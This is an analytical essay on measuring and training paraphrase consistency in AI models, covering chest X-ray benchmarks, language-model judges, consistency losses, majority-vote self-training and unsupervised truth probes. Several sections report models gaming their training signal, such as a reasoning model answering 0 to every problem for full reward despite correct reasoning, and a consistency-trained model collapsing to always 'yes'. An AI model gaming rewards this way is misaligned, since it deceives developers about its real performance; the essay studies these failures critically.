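Embeddings, which represent a text as a long list of numbers, recognise synonyms that word overlap misses, but they have similar trouble with negation. An appendix to *PSF-Med* describes a filter that keeps pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, a threshold based on 100 pairs inspected by two annotators. The paper reports the average distance between a question and its paraphrase as 0.237 for synonyms, 0.253 for changes of syntax and 0.274 for negation patterns, with standard deviations between 0.035 and 0.046. If the embeddings have unit length, which fits the paper's other averages,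 a similarity of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, so the typical negation passes the filter easily. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a threshold strict enough to reject half the negations would also reject about a fifth of the synonyms and three tenths of the syntactic changes.

Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore added the word list and excluded pairs in which one question asks about presence and the other about absence. This catches "ruled out", but no list covers every way of asking about absence, and theirs omits "free of". A list of negations also misses other changes in meaning. To explain why a model that uses the image might flip its answer, they contrast "Is there a mass?" with "Could this be a nodule?" Radiologists distinguish masses from nodules by size, and "could" requires less certainty than "is", so a model may be right to answer these two questions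 differently.

Replacing a term with a synonym can also change the question. *PSF-Med* rewords pneumothorax as "a collapsed lung" and atelectasis as "lung collapse" in examples of equivalent questions that received opposite answers. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, while atelectasis is a loss of air from lung tissue, often in only part of the lung. Someone who is asked about "lung collapse" could reasonably take it to mean either.

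The last column of the table tests for two-way entailment. Two yes/no questions are equivalent if a yes to either one guarantees a yes to the other. This is the right criterion for all five rewordings, but a person or a program has to apply it.

### How PSF-Med applies the test

In the current version of *PSF-Med*, dated April 2026, GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question, and GPT-5-mini checked them against a ten-category rubric. GPT-5-mini was to keep a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This left an average of 3.5 paraphrases per question.

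To check the judge, Sadanandan and Behzadan gave 500 pairs to Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company. The two judges agreed on 458 of them, or 91.6%. This is evidence that the judge is reliable, but both judges could make the same mistake. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen the validation.

The disagreements do set a minimum on the judges' errors, because one judge must be wrong in each of the 42 disputed pairs. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 8.4%, so at least one judge is wrong on 4.2% or more. Some of those errors will be rejections of good paraphrases, which do less harm. But if 4.2% of the kept paraphrases did reverse the answer, a perfect reader would flip on 4.2% of them. On MIMIC, the fully fine-tuned MedGemma-4B flips on 3.3% of paraphrases and the version with targeted fine-tuning on 4.2%. Differences between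 models with flip rates this low are too small to interpret without a better estimate of the fault rate.

The judge rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used a negation pattern, and Sadanandan and Behzadan moved these into a separate set. GPT-4 had instructions to preserve clinical meaning, so asking a capable model for an equivalent question does not guarantee getting one.

It is less clear whether the filter removed the negations. A breakdown of the filtered paraphrases still lists 16,714 negation patterns, 18% of the total. If these were the 6.7% that survived the filter, GPT-4 would have written about 250,000 negation patterns, but six paraphrases for each of the 26,850 questions add up to only about 161,000 paraphrases of all types. Either the breakdown predates the filter or the label has two meanings. The main text gives "Can X be identified?" as an example of a "negation-adjacent"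 paraphrase, though that question contains no negation.

This matters because negation paraphrases have a flip rate of 39.4%, compared with 7.2% to 10.4% for the other four types. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the high rate to changes of framing that preserve the meaning, but faulty paraphrases could also produce it. By the formula above, a model with a true flip rate of 8% would have a measured rate of 39.4% if about 37% of its negation paraphrases reversed the answer, and the judge rejected far more than 37%.

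### Two tables that disagree about MedGemma

As the chest X-ray comparison showed, the order of the two MedGemma models reverses between two tables in *PSF-Med*, the one on image use and the one limited to judge-filtered paraphrases.

| | Table on image use | Judge-filtered table |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 6.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| What counts as a flip | Any paraphrase of a question | Each paraphrase separately |
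| MIMIC questions | 2,499, all about presence | 3,266, of which 956 about presence |

The different counting rules cannot fully explain the discrepancy. If a model flips on 10.6% of paraphrases, and one flip is enough to count a question as flipped, it must flip on at least about 10.6% of questions. This minimum can shift slightly when questions have unequal numbers of paraphrases. MedGemma-27B's 9.4% is below it, so the two tables almost certainly describe different data.

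The table on image use most likely comes from an earlier, larger question set that GPT-5-mini had not screened, although the text presents its flip rates as those of the filtered table restricted to presence questions. The table on image use has 2,499 MIMIC questions about the presence of a finding, while the filtered benchmark has only 956. Two other MIMIC analyses in the paper use 4,407 and 4,998 questions, more than the 3,266 that remain after filtering. CheXagent also has a row in the table on image use but none in the filtered table.

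The cause of the reversal is harder to establish. On the set of 4,998 questions, MedGemma-4B flipped on 4.8% of individual paraphrases, compared with 6.7% after filtering. Removing faulty paraphrases should have lowered that rate, so the change of questions or the loss of some easy paraphrases must have raised it by more. The counting rule may also have contributed. A model that flips on few questions, but on most of the paraphrases of each, does well under the any-paraphrase rule and badly when each paraphrase is counted separately. The paper doesn't report how MedGemma-27B's flips are distributed across questions. Running both models on the same 956 questions and reporting flips under both counting rules would establish the cause.

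Until then, the flip rates in the table on image use are weak evidence for a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. If the earlier set contained reversed questions, a model that understood them would have a higher flip rate, and some of the flips in MedGemma-4B's 18.2% may be correct answers. This problem doesn't affect the other two measures in that table, which compare answers to the same question with different images.

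### Checking paraphrases against people

In a July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues combined several checks on their paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following instructions such as to reorder the clauses or use a particular tone. The researchers discarded trivial rewordings, those with a word overlap of 80% or more. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the questions in each remaining pair asked for the same thing, and a smaller model trained on entailment tested whether each question entailed the other. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

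These figures are high, but GSM8K had an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question. If the remaining 7.6% of paraphrases all changed the right answer, and did so independently, a perfect solver would give at least one conflicting answer on about 49% of questions. GPT-4.1 did so on only 15%, so most of the disputed paraphrases probably didn't change the answer, or they were concentrated in a few questions. However, a fault rate of just under 2% would give a perfect solver the same 15%. The study's finding that strong models contradict themselves on GSM8K is therefore less secure than its finding about weak models.

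A stricter rerun by Faghih and colleagues supports this reading. They kept a paraphrase only if a second judge also accepted it, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 97.7% on GSM8K. The table shows mismatch rates for some of the models.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
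| Qwen-3 32B | 4.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3% | 23.1% | 22.5% |
| *Paraphrases per question* | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |

They conclude that loose filtering did not cause the instability, and the evidence for this is good for the weaker models. But requiring GPT-5's agreement halved the mismatch rate for GPT-4.1-mini and cut it by about a third for GPT-4.1, as one would expect if faulty paraphrases inflate the best models' rates most.

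The bottom row shows a reason not to trust any single judge. GPT-5.4-mini removed nearly half of the paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, while GPT-5 removed about one in seven. The two judges come from the same company but evidently applied very different standards for what counts as the same question. Although GPT-5.4-mini removed more paraphrases, its filtering did not lower the GPT models' mismatch rates as much as GPT-5's did.

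In *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues asked doctors what they would do about the patient described in each text, rather than whether two texts were equivalent. GPT-4o rewrote medical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Before changing the gender, the researchers used a word list to remove cases in which gender was medically relevant. Ten doctors and five language models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. Three doctors read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case.

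The right answer for each case is the recommendation that the majority of doctors gave on the original version. The researchers then kept only cases in which the majority gave the same recommendation after the rewrite. On these cases, averaged over the three decisions and four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. DeepSeek had lost more than 12 points under every kind of rewrite before the restriction, so cases whose right answer changed in the rewrite explain little of its loss.

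The doctors' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is a poor baseline because the selection nearly guarantees a small change. If the majority answer is the same in both versions, at least two of the three doctors must be right each time, so their average accuracy can change only when a unanimous vote becomes split or a split vote becomes unanimous. The models had no part in the selection, so their drops in accuracy are better evidence.

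Gourabathina and colleagues point out that an unchanged yes/no recommendation does not prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent. A more anxious tone might make a case more urgent while the answer to "Does this patient need a visit?" remains yes. An unchanged right answer is enough for scoring that one question, but not for scoring a full written recommendation.

Their results also show that ranking models by stability can be misleading. MedGemma-27B lost the least, but it had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original cases.

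Checks of this kind take a lot of expert work. The doctors supplied 7,356 annotations to cover 2,454 of the benchmark's 6,232 case versions. A less laborious plan is to have experts review a random sample of the paraphrases that an automatic filter has kept, and to use the fault rate they find in the formula for $q$. The sample has to be fairly large. If experts find no faults in 100 paraphrases, the true rate could still be about 3%, which with five paraphrases per question would give a perfect reader a flip rate of 14%.

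### When the filter is too strict

A filter can also remove valid paraphrases, and a strict one may leave only rewordings that are easy for every model. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured this loss for the judge in their study of guard models, which classify a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. The judge, Qwen 1.5 4B, also wrote the paraphrases. They tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, counting those rated at least 4 out of 5 as equivalent.

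| Minimum confidence for a yes | Accepted pairs that were equivalent | Equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| 0.80 | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.98 | 91.7% | 6.5% |

The paper's main text cites precision above 90% as evidence that the judge is reliable. At that precision, the judge accepted only 24 pairs and missed 316 of the 338 equivalent pairs.

The 64.1% in the top row doesn't mean that a third of the study's paraphrases were faulty, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most candidates from a paraphrasing model probably are. If 90% of the candidates were valid, about 98% of the accepted ones would be valid at the same error rates. That estimate is optimistic, because a subtly altered paraphrase is harder to spot than two unrelated sentences.

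Some of the examples that Pinneri and Louizos present as paraphrases seem to change the meaning. In one, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still admit people with permission. LLaMA Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 for the original to 0.90 for the paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos count this as inconsistency, but the second instruction is milder, and a careful human moderator might also rate it as safer.

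Rejecting valid paraphrases matters most when they are the difficult ones. For MedGemma-4B, *PSF-Med* reports flip rates of 7.2% for synonyms, 12.1% for syntax changes, 18.7% for switches between formal and casual language, and 28.4% for negation-adjacent wording. The unweighted average is 16.6%. A filter that removed the last two types would lower it to 9.7% without any change in the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that a stricter similarity threshold would exclude more of the cases where models fail. Some of those failures will be real and others will result from faulty paraphrases, and the similarity score cannot distinguish between them.

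Faghih and colleagues address part of this problem by limiting word overlap, so a paraphrase must change the wording by a minimum amount as well as pass a test of meaning. An evaluator can also publish the flip rate for each type of paraphrase and the share of each type that the filter rejected. Readers can then see whether a low overall flip rate comes from the model's consistency or from an easy set of rewordings.

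Rejected paraphrases can still be useful as meaning-changing edits if someone establishes their new right answers. For example, an evaluator could measure paired correctness on "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Is the chest free of pleural effusion?" The question "Can pleural effusion be ruled out?" is a less suitable match for the first question because "no" can be a defensible answer to both. On an unclear X-ray, a radiologist might see no effusion but be unable to rule one out.

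### Valid paraphrases and ungrounded answers

Even when a paraphrase preserves the question's meaning, a model can give the same answer to both versions without using the image. Filtering out paraphrases that change the question stops the score from unfairly penalizing models that read the question, but it doesn't add a penalty for ignoring the image.

In the judge-filtered table of *PSF-Med*, a full fine-tune of MedGemma-4B has the lowest flip rate on MIMIC. *Consistent but Dangerous* reports that a full fine-tune of the same model kept most of its answers when the X-ray was removed. The paraphrases could not have revealed this, however carefully the judge screened them, because every version of the question came with the same image.

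## What happens when consistency becomes the training target

An evaluator who doesn't notice that a model ignores the image may pick the wrong model. When developers train a model to be consistent, the same oversight can make the model worse, because ignoring the evidence is often the easiest way to give consistent answers. Researchers have tried this kind of training on chest X-ray models, on language models that solve math and science problems, and on probes that look for what a model internally represents as true.

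### A loss that any constant answer minimises

In their paper on mechanistically guided LoRA, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B to give the same yes/no answer to different wordings of a question. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In this case, the added weights were about 0.1% of the total and were in layers 15 to 19. The training did not change the part of the model that encodes the X-ray.

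Let $p$ be the probability of yes for the original question and $p'$ the probability of yes for a paraphrase. Their consistency loss is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \tfrac12\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\big]$$

With only two possible answers, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \tfrac12\,(p-p')(m-m'), \qquad m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

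where $m$ is the margin in favour of yes. The two differences always have the same sign, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = p'$. One example in the paper pairs "Is there pleural effusion?", with a margin of 8.75, and "Is pleural fluid present?", with a margin of -0.625. The loss for that pair is about 3.05.

Like the consistency score, this loss does not depend on the right answer. It is zero for a model that reads perfectly, but also for one that always says yes or one that judges by the name of the disease.

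When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model on this loss alone, it answered yes to every question after one pass through the training data. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose correct answer was yes. They argue that a constant answer is easier to learn because the model doesn't have to understand the image or the question.

They then added a term that penalises wrong answers. With $y$ as the right answer, the combined loss is

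$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} - \lambda\,[\log p(y) + \log p'(y)]$$

and they set $\lambda$ to 1. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, a constant model now has a loss of at least 1.39, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of one half. A model that always says yes with near certainty does far worse, because it is confidently wrong half the time.

The added term prevented the collapse. On 158 MIMIC questions, half of which have yes as the correct answer, the trained model answered yes 76 times and no 82 times. The number of questions with a flip fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On 250 balanced PadChest questions, the share with a flip fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

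The size of the reduction on MIMIC is somewhat uncertain. The paper describes 200 evaluation pairs chosen because the original model's margin was close to zero. If the 158 questions came from that selection, any retraining would probably have produced some of the improvement, because a retrained model is close to its decision boundary on different questions.

### Whether the trained model relies on the wording

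The accuracy term rules out constant answers but not guessing from the question. In the earlier example, a guesser that knows only the name of the finding is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a reader of the X-rays is right on 85. If each has the same confidence in all its answers, and that confidence matches its accuracy, the guesser's accuracy penalty is about 0.65 and the reader's about 0.85. The guesser's consistency loss is zero, while the reader's is above zero if its probabilities shift between wordings. The guesser therefore has the lower combined loss, and training would favour it, even with equal numbers of yes and no answers overall.

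This may have happened to the fine-tuned MedGemma. *Consistent but Dangerous* found that the targeted version kept more of its answers when the X-ray was removed than the released model did. The paper doesn't say whether this is the model trained in the LoRA paper. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the same layers and LoRA settings but mention only the KL loss and no accuracy term.

Several pieces of evidence suggest it is the same model, or one trained in the same way. Training on the KL loss alone had produced a model that always said yes, which would have been right on 81% of the PadChest questions. The targeted version was right on 71.7%, so it did not always say yes. In *Attention Without Grounding*, which uses the same numbers of MIMIC and PadChest questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan state that they reused the trained model from the LoRA paper. They have also released later versions trained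 on more data. saillab's model cards, *MedGemma-4B Targeted LoRA (Layers 15-19)* and *MedGemma-4B Full LoRA (Layers 0-33)*, list both an accuracy loss and a KL loss. According to the second card, the full version flips least but relies more on the wording than the targeted one does.

Most likely, the accuracy term prevented constant answers without making the model's answers depend on the right evidence. This does not mean the trained models ignore the X-ray. When Sadanandan and Behzadan hid one patch of the image at a time, the areas inside the radiologists' boxes accounted for 14.8% of the total effect on the released model's answers, compared with 14.7% for the targeted version and 18.0% for the full one. These are shares of the image's total effect on each model, so they can stay level or rise even if the image matters less overall.

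### Removing one cause of flips

Feature clamping, which lowered both flips and text-only agreement in *PSF-Med*, differs in having no training target. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few dozen of which are active at a time. They looked for features whose activity differed between two wordings that received opposite answers, and feature 3818 in layer 17 stood out.

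To test whether it causes flips, they took 158 pairs with opposite answers and removed the feature's change from the model's state for the paraphrase. On average, this recovered 44.8% of the lost margin, and it restored the original answer in 23 cases. In the same number of pairs without a flip, removing the change shifted the margin by only 0.03 on average. They then removed the feature from every input:

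$$x_{\text{clamped}} = x - f_{3818}\,w_{3818}$$

where $x$ is the internal state, $f_{3818}$ is how active the feature is and $w_{3818}$ is its direction. The table shows the results on 4,407 MIMIC questions, with flips counted by the any-paraphrase rule. The control is a feature of similar strength that has no connection with flips. Normalising means that a program rewrites each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

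| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer after an image swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Clamp feature 3818 | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Clamp the control feature | 15.4% | 78.1% | 66.3% | 30.9% |
| Normalise the question | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
| Clamp 3818 and normalise | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |

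In the control, clamping five other features that predict flips lowered the flip rate only to 14.1%, so it is unlikely that interfering with just any feature would have had the same effect. On PadChest, clamping feature 3818 reduced flips from 42.4% to 33.8%.

Normalising the questions can lower the flip rate without changing the model. If the program recognised every finding and synonym, it would turn all wordings of a question into the same text, and a model without random sampling would never flip. In practice, the program left 12% of questions unchanged. Normalising barely affected the two image tests.

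However, the two papers disagree about what feature 3818 responds to. *PSF-Med* describes it as responding to formal wording and reports an activity of 0 to 50 for "Does this show X?" The LoRA paper reports 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for questions about ruling out a finding, and concludes that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about absence. If the LoRA paper is right, clamping may remove information the model needs. The model might then give the same answer to "Is there an effusion?" and "Is the chest free of effusion?" A set of reversed questions would detect this, but the flip rate and the image tests would not.

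The LoRA paper also found that training worked slightly better away from this feature than near it. On 355 validation questions, training the nearby layers, 15 to 19, reduced the average difference in margin between wordings by 80%. Training layers 5 to 9, chosen at random, reduced it by 84%, and training layers 0 to 10 reduced it by 86%. The feature was a clue to the cause of flips, but its location did not predict where training would reduce them most.

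### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning for mathematical problems normally rewards a model for reaching a known right answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with the model's own majority vote. The model answers each problem $n$ times, and each answer $y_i$ earns

$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}\{y_i = \text{majority}(y_1,\dots,y_n)\}$$

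This is a consistency score over repeated answers to the same problem. Shafayat and colleagues chose it because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer. They expected it to remain a useful signal as long as the vote stayed more accurate.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of 100 problems. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, so its average accuracy is 48%. If training without an answer key makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model is now always wrong on those 30 problems. Training also removes the disagreement between answers that had been a warning about them, because the model now gives the same answer every time on all 100 problems.

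*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem converges to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Training on many problems at once can end much worse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites experiments by Shafayat and colleagues as evidence that performance can improve at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of training Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. The model had to work out how to prepare a sucrose solution in one problem and the maximum speed of a wheel in another. Its reasoning reached the right results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. It received the full reward because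 all its attempts agreed.

At the start, 0 was probably not the model's most likely answer to either problem, so the proof alone does not explain this case. A better explanation is that the model uses the same weights to answer every problem, so learning to write 0 everywhere guarantees agreement even on problems where its answers would otherwise vary. MedGemma failed in the same way when it always answered yes. Developers cannot detect this failure from the reward, so they need at least a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

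The survey also describes MM-UPT, which applies majority-vote rewards to questions about images. A model that answered each question from its wording alone, and gave the same answer every time, would earn the full reward here too.

### Keeping the vote from collapsing

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased problems to make the vote harder to exploit. In one version, the majority answer to the original problem serves as the label for the rephrased problem, and vice versa. With three Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training. Under Co-rewarding, accuracy stayed stable on both the original and the rephrased problems and ended higher.

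A second wording makes a false majority caused by phrasing less likely. But a model that answers 0 to both wordings still receives the full reward, so training rewards collapse as much as before. Co-rewarding evidently kept these models from collapsing in the reported runs, which is useful, but models could still collapse in longer runs.

The other version of Co-rewarding guards against the constant answer more directly, by taking its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. If the copy never changed, a model that always answered 0 would earn a reward only on problems that the copy had also answered with 0. Because the copy does change, the protection lasts until the copy also answers 0 to every problem. The drawback is that the copy's errors become labels.

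The 2026 survey describes a newer remedy, TTRL-Guard, which monitors the votes for disappearing right answers and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. Without an answer key, such a method can infer which answers are right only from indirect signs. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

Other methods compare the reasoning as well as the final answers, which, according to the survey, reportedly makes training more stable. Comparing the reasoning might have helped with the two science problems, where the reasoning contradicted the final answer. However, a model could learn to produce the same faulty reasoning every time.

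### Looking for truth in a statement and its negation

A constant answer can't satisfy a training target that requires some answers to differ. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method with such a requirement, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe without labels to find out which statements a language model represents as true. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state.

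For each yes/no question, CCS creates one version with the answer yes and one with the answer no. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true, the loss for the question is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy it by giving every statement a probability of one half. The second term, called the confidence term, prevents this by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. When both are one half, this term is 0.25. No single probability given to every statement can bring the total loss below 0.2.

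A probe can still reach zero loss by calling every yes version true and every no version false, which amounts to answering yes to every question. Burns and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the yes versions' average internal state from each yes version's state, and doing the same for the no versions. A linear probe then gives both groups the same average score before conversion to a probability, so it cannot put all of one group above the threshold and all of the other below.

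Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also remained accurate when the prompts encouraged the models to give wrong answers. Comparing the probe's answers with known labels showed that it had found something related to truth in those datasets. Its low loss did not show this.

### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

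Farquhar, Varma and colleagues made the main case against this method in their 2023 paper *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*.

1. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. It could be whether the question mentions a banana.
2. Define a probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$.
3. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too.
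4. CCS takes the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ as its answer to the question, and this average equals $h(q)$. The probe therefore reports the arbitrary rule with a perfect loss.

They also prove that any probe can be turned into one with different answers and the same loss. Exchanging $p^+$ and $p^-$ for any chosen set of questions leaves both terms of the loss unchanged and reverses the answers to those questions. In particular, exchanging them for every question turns a probe for truth into a probe for falsehood with the same loss.

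A real probe is more constrained than this, because it can only use features it can read linearly from the model's internal state. So the proof shows that the loss does not single out truth, but it does not show that trained probes fail to find it. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether they do.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about the sentiment of film reviews. The same word appeared in both versions of each question, so it carried no information about the right answer. The probes tended to separate the prompts by this word instead of by sentiment. In another experiment, the prompts gave the opinion of a character named Alice, who was right no more often than chance, and the probes' outputs tended to match her opinion. Other unsupervised methods made similar mistakes. They conclude that these methods find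 whatever feature is most prominent in the model's internal state.

The added word is a shortcut that remains when the statement is negated, just as the name of the disease remains when an X-ray question is reworded. CCS requires the probe's output to change between a statement and its negation, but it doesn't check that the change is in the right direction. Paired correctness checks the direction, which requires labels.

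### Replies and later probes

Burns anticipated part of the problem in an essay published alongside the CCS paper. He argued that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, such as its own view and its prediction of what a person would say. If so, a little extra information would be enough to choose between them. The experiments with added words weaken this argument, because nobody would have expected the presence of "Banana" to be one of those features. The argument may still hold for natural text without planted distractors.

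Emmons questioned in 2023 how much the consistency loss contributes. He pointed out that in the original results, principal component analysis reached 97% of CCS's accuracy when applied to the differences between the yes and no versions. This standard technique finds the direction in which the data vary most and has no consistency requirement. Most of CCS's success therefore came from comparing a statement with its negation, which fits the view that CCS finds the most prominent difference.

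*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to make distractors less prominent. It groups similar internal states and normalises each group separately. If one group contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, normalising largely removes the difference between the groups before the states reach the probe. This made probes considerably better at finding the intended answers despite distractors. But Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not separate what the model knows from what it attributes to a simulated character.

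In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues used labels instead. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained supervised probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. The best probe, which also used pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is better evidence than a low CCS loss because the test separates the truth from what the model says. However, the method requires correct answers to at least the easier questions.

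### What each remedy adds

For chest X-ray models, *Consistent but Dangerous* proposes a loss that rewards consistency only when the answer differs from the model's answer without the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan leave testing it to future work, but like CORAL's reward for changed answers, it encourages a change without checking that the new answer is right. The targeted MedGemma's guesses without the X-ray were nearly always right on PadChest, so rewarding it for answering differently would push it towards error. The imaginary program that outputs yes for any X-ray and no when there is none would earn the reward.

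Changing the training data is a more promising approach. *A small, MedGemma-faithful chest-X-ray model*, a model card that accompanies Sadanandan's 2026 dissertation, describes a model whose data contain equal numbers of yes and no answers for each finding. The name of the finding therefore doesn't help predict the answer, and a text-only model scores 50%. On two collections from hospitals not used in training, the model reached 67.1% and 68.6% accuracy, with flip rates of 4.9% and 6.0%. This accuracy is modest, but everything above 50% must come from the images.

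The card also compares three sets of wordings for the same training questions, with eight training runs for each set. The flip rates are high enough to suggest that the card uses the any-paraphrase rule to count flips.

| Wordings in training | Flip rate | Flip rate on unseen wordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paraphrases | 4.8% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
| One fixed wording | 67.1% | 65.9% | 66.8% |
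| Style of wording linked to the answer | 88.4% | 87.4% | 58.1% |

Training on many wordings made the model both more accurate and more consistent. The middle column is the fairer test because its models were trained on half of the paraphrases and tested on 24 wordings from the other half. The low 4.8% is therefore mostly due to familiarity with the wordings. In the last row, paraphrasing disturbs the planted shortcut, so the shortcut shows up in the flip rate.

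Balancing the data does not remove shortcuts within the image, such as a chest drain beside a collapsed lung. The table lists this remedy alongside the others.

| Remedy | What it adds to consistency | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy term | Right answers to the training questions | The model guesses from the wording |
| Feature clamping | Evidence about one cause of flips | Other causes remain, and the feature may carry useful information |
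| Votes across rephrased problems | A second wording | The model gives the same wrong answer to both |
| Labels from a slowly updated copy | Votes that the model cannot change quickly | The copy is wrong, or catches up |
| Normalising groups before probing | Less prominent distractors | The probe finds a simulated character's view |
| Supervised probe | Right answers to some questions | The probe fails on harder questions |
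| Balanced answers for each finding | Questions that do not reveal the answer | The model uses a shortcut in the image |

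## Language-model judges and open-ended answers

An answer key shows whether a consistent model is also right. Many uses of language models have no answer key, such as giving advice on a moral problem, planning for a hurricane, or forecasting an event. Without a key, there is little to show whether a stable answer is a good one, though these are the cases where a consistency score is most tempting.

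### Right in both orders

Developers often use a language model as a judge by showing it a question with two answers and asking which is better. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 2,092 questions from medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. Each question has a correct answer and a flawed one, in which GPT-4o inserted a single error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. The judge should always prefer the correct answer, so the test has an answer key.

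The researchers then altered each pair in three ways that should not affect the verdict. For style, GPT-4o rewrote the text in a more formal, authoritative tone while keeping its length within 20% of the original. For length, it padded the flawed answer to about twice its original length and left the correct one unchanged. For position, the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

They report both consistency and paired correctness. If $v$ and $v'$ are the answers that the judge prefers before and after the change, and $a^*$ is the correct answer, then

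$$P[v = v'] = P[v = v' = a^*] + P[v = v' \ne a^*]$$

and the last term is the share of verdicts that are stable but wrong.

| Judge | Style: same verdict | Style: right both times | Length: same verdict | Length: right both times | Position: same verdict | Position: right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.0% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 93.7% | 88.0% |
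| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 90.3% | 66.7% | 62.0% | 87.3% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.1% | 95.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.6% | 82.8% | 58.6% | 51.0% | 80.9% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders 80.9% of the time but was right both times in 61.0% of cases, so in about a fifth of cases it chose the same wrong answer twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 1.6% of cases. A judge that chose at random each time would be consistent in 50% of cases and right both times in 25%.

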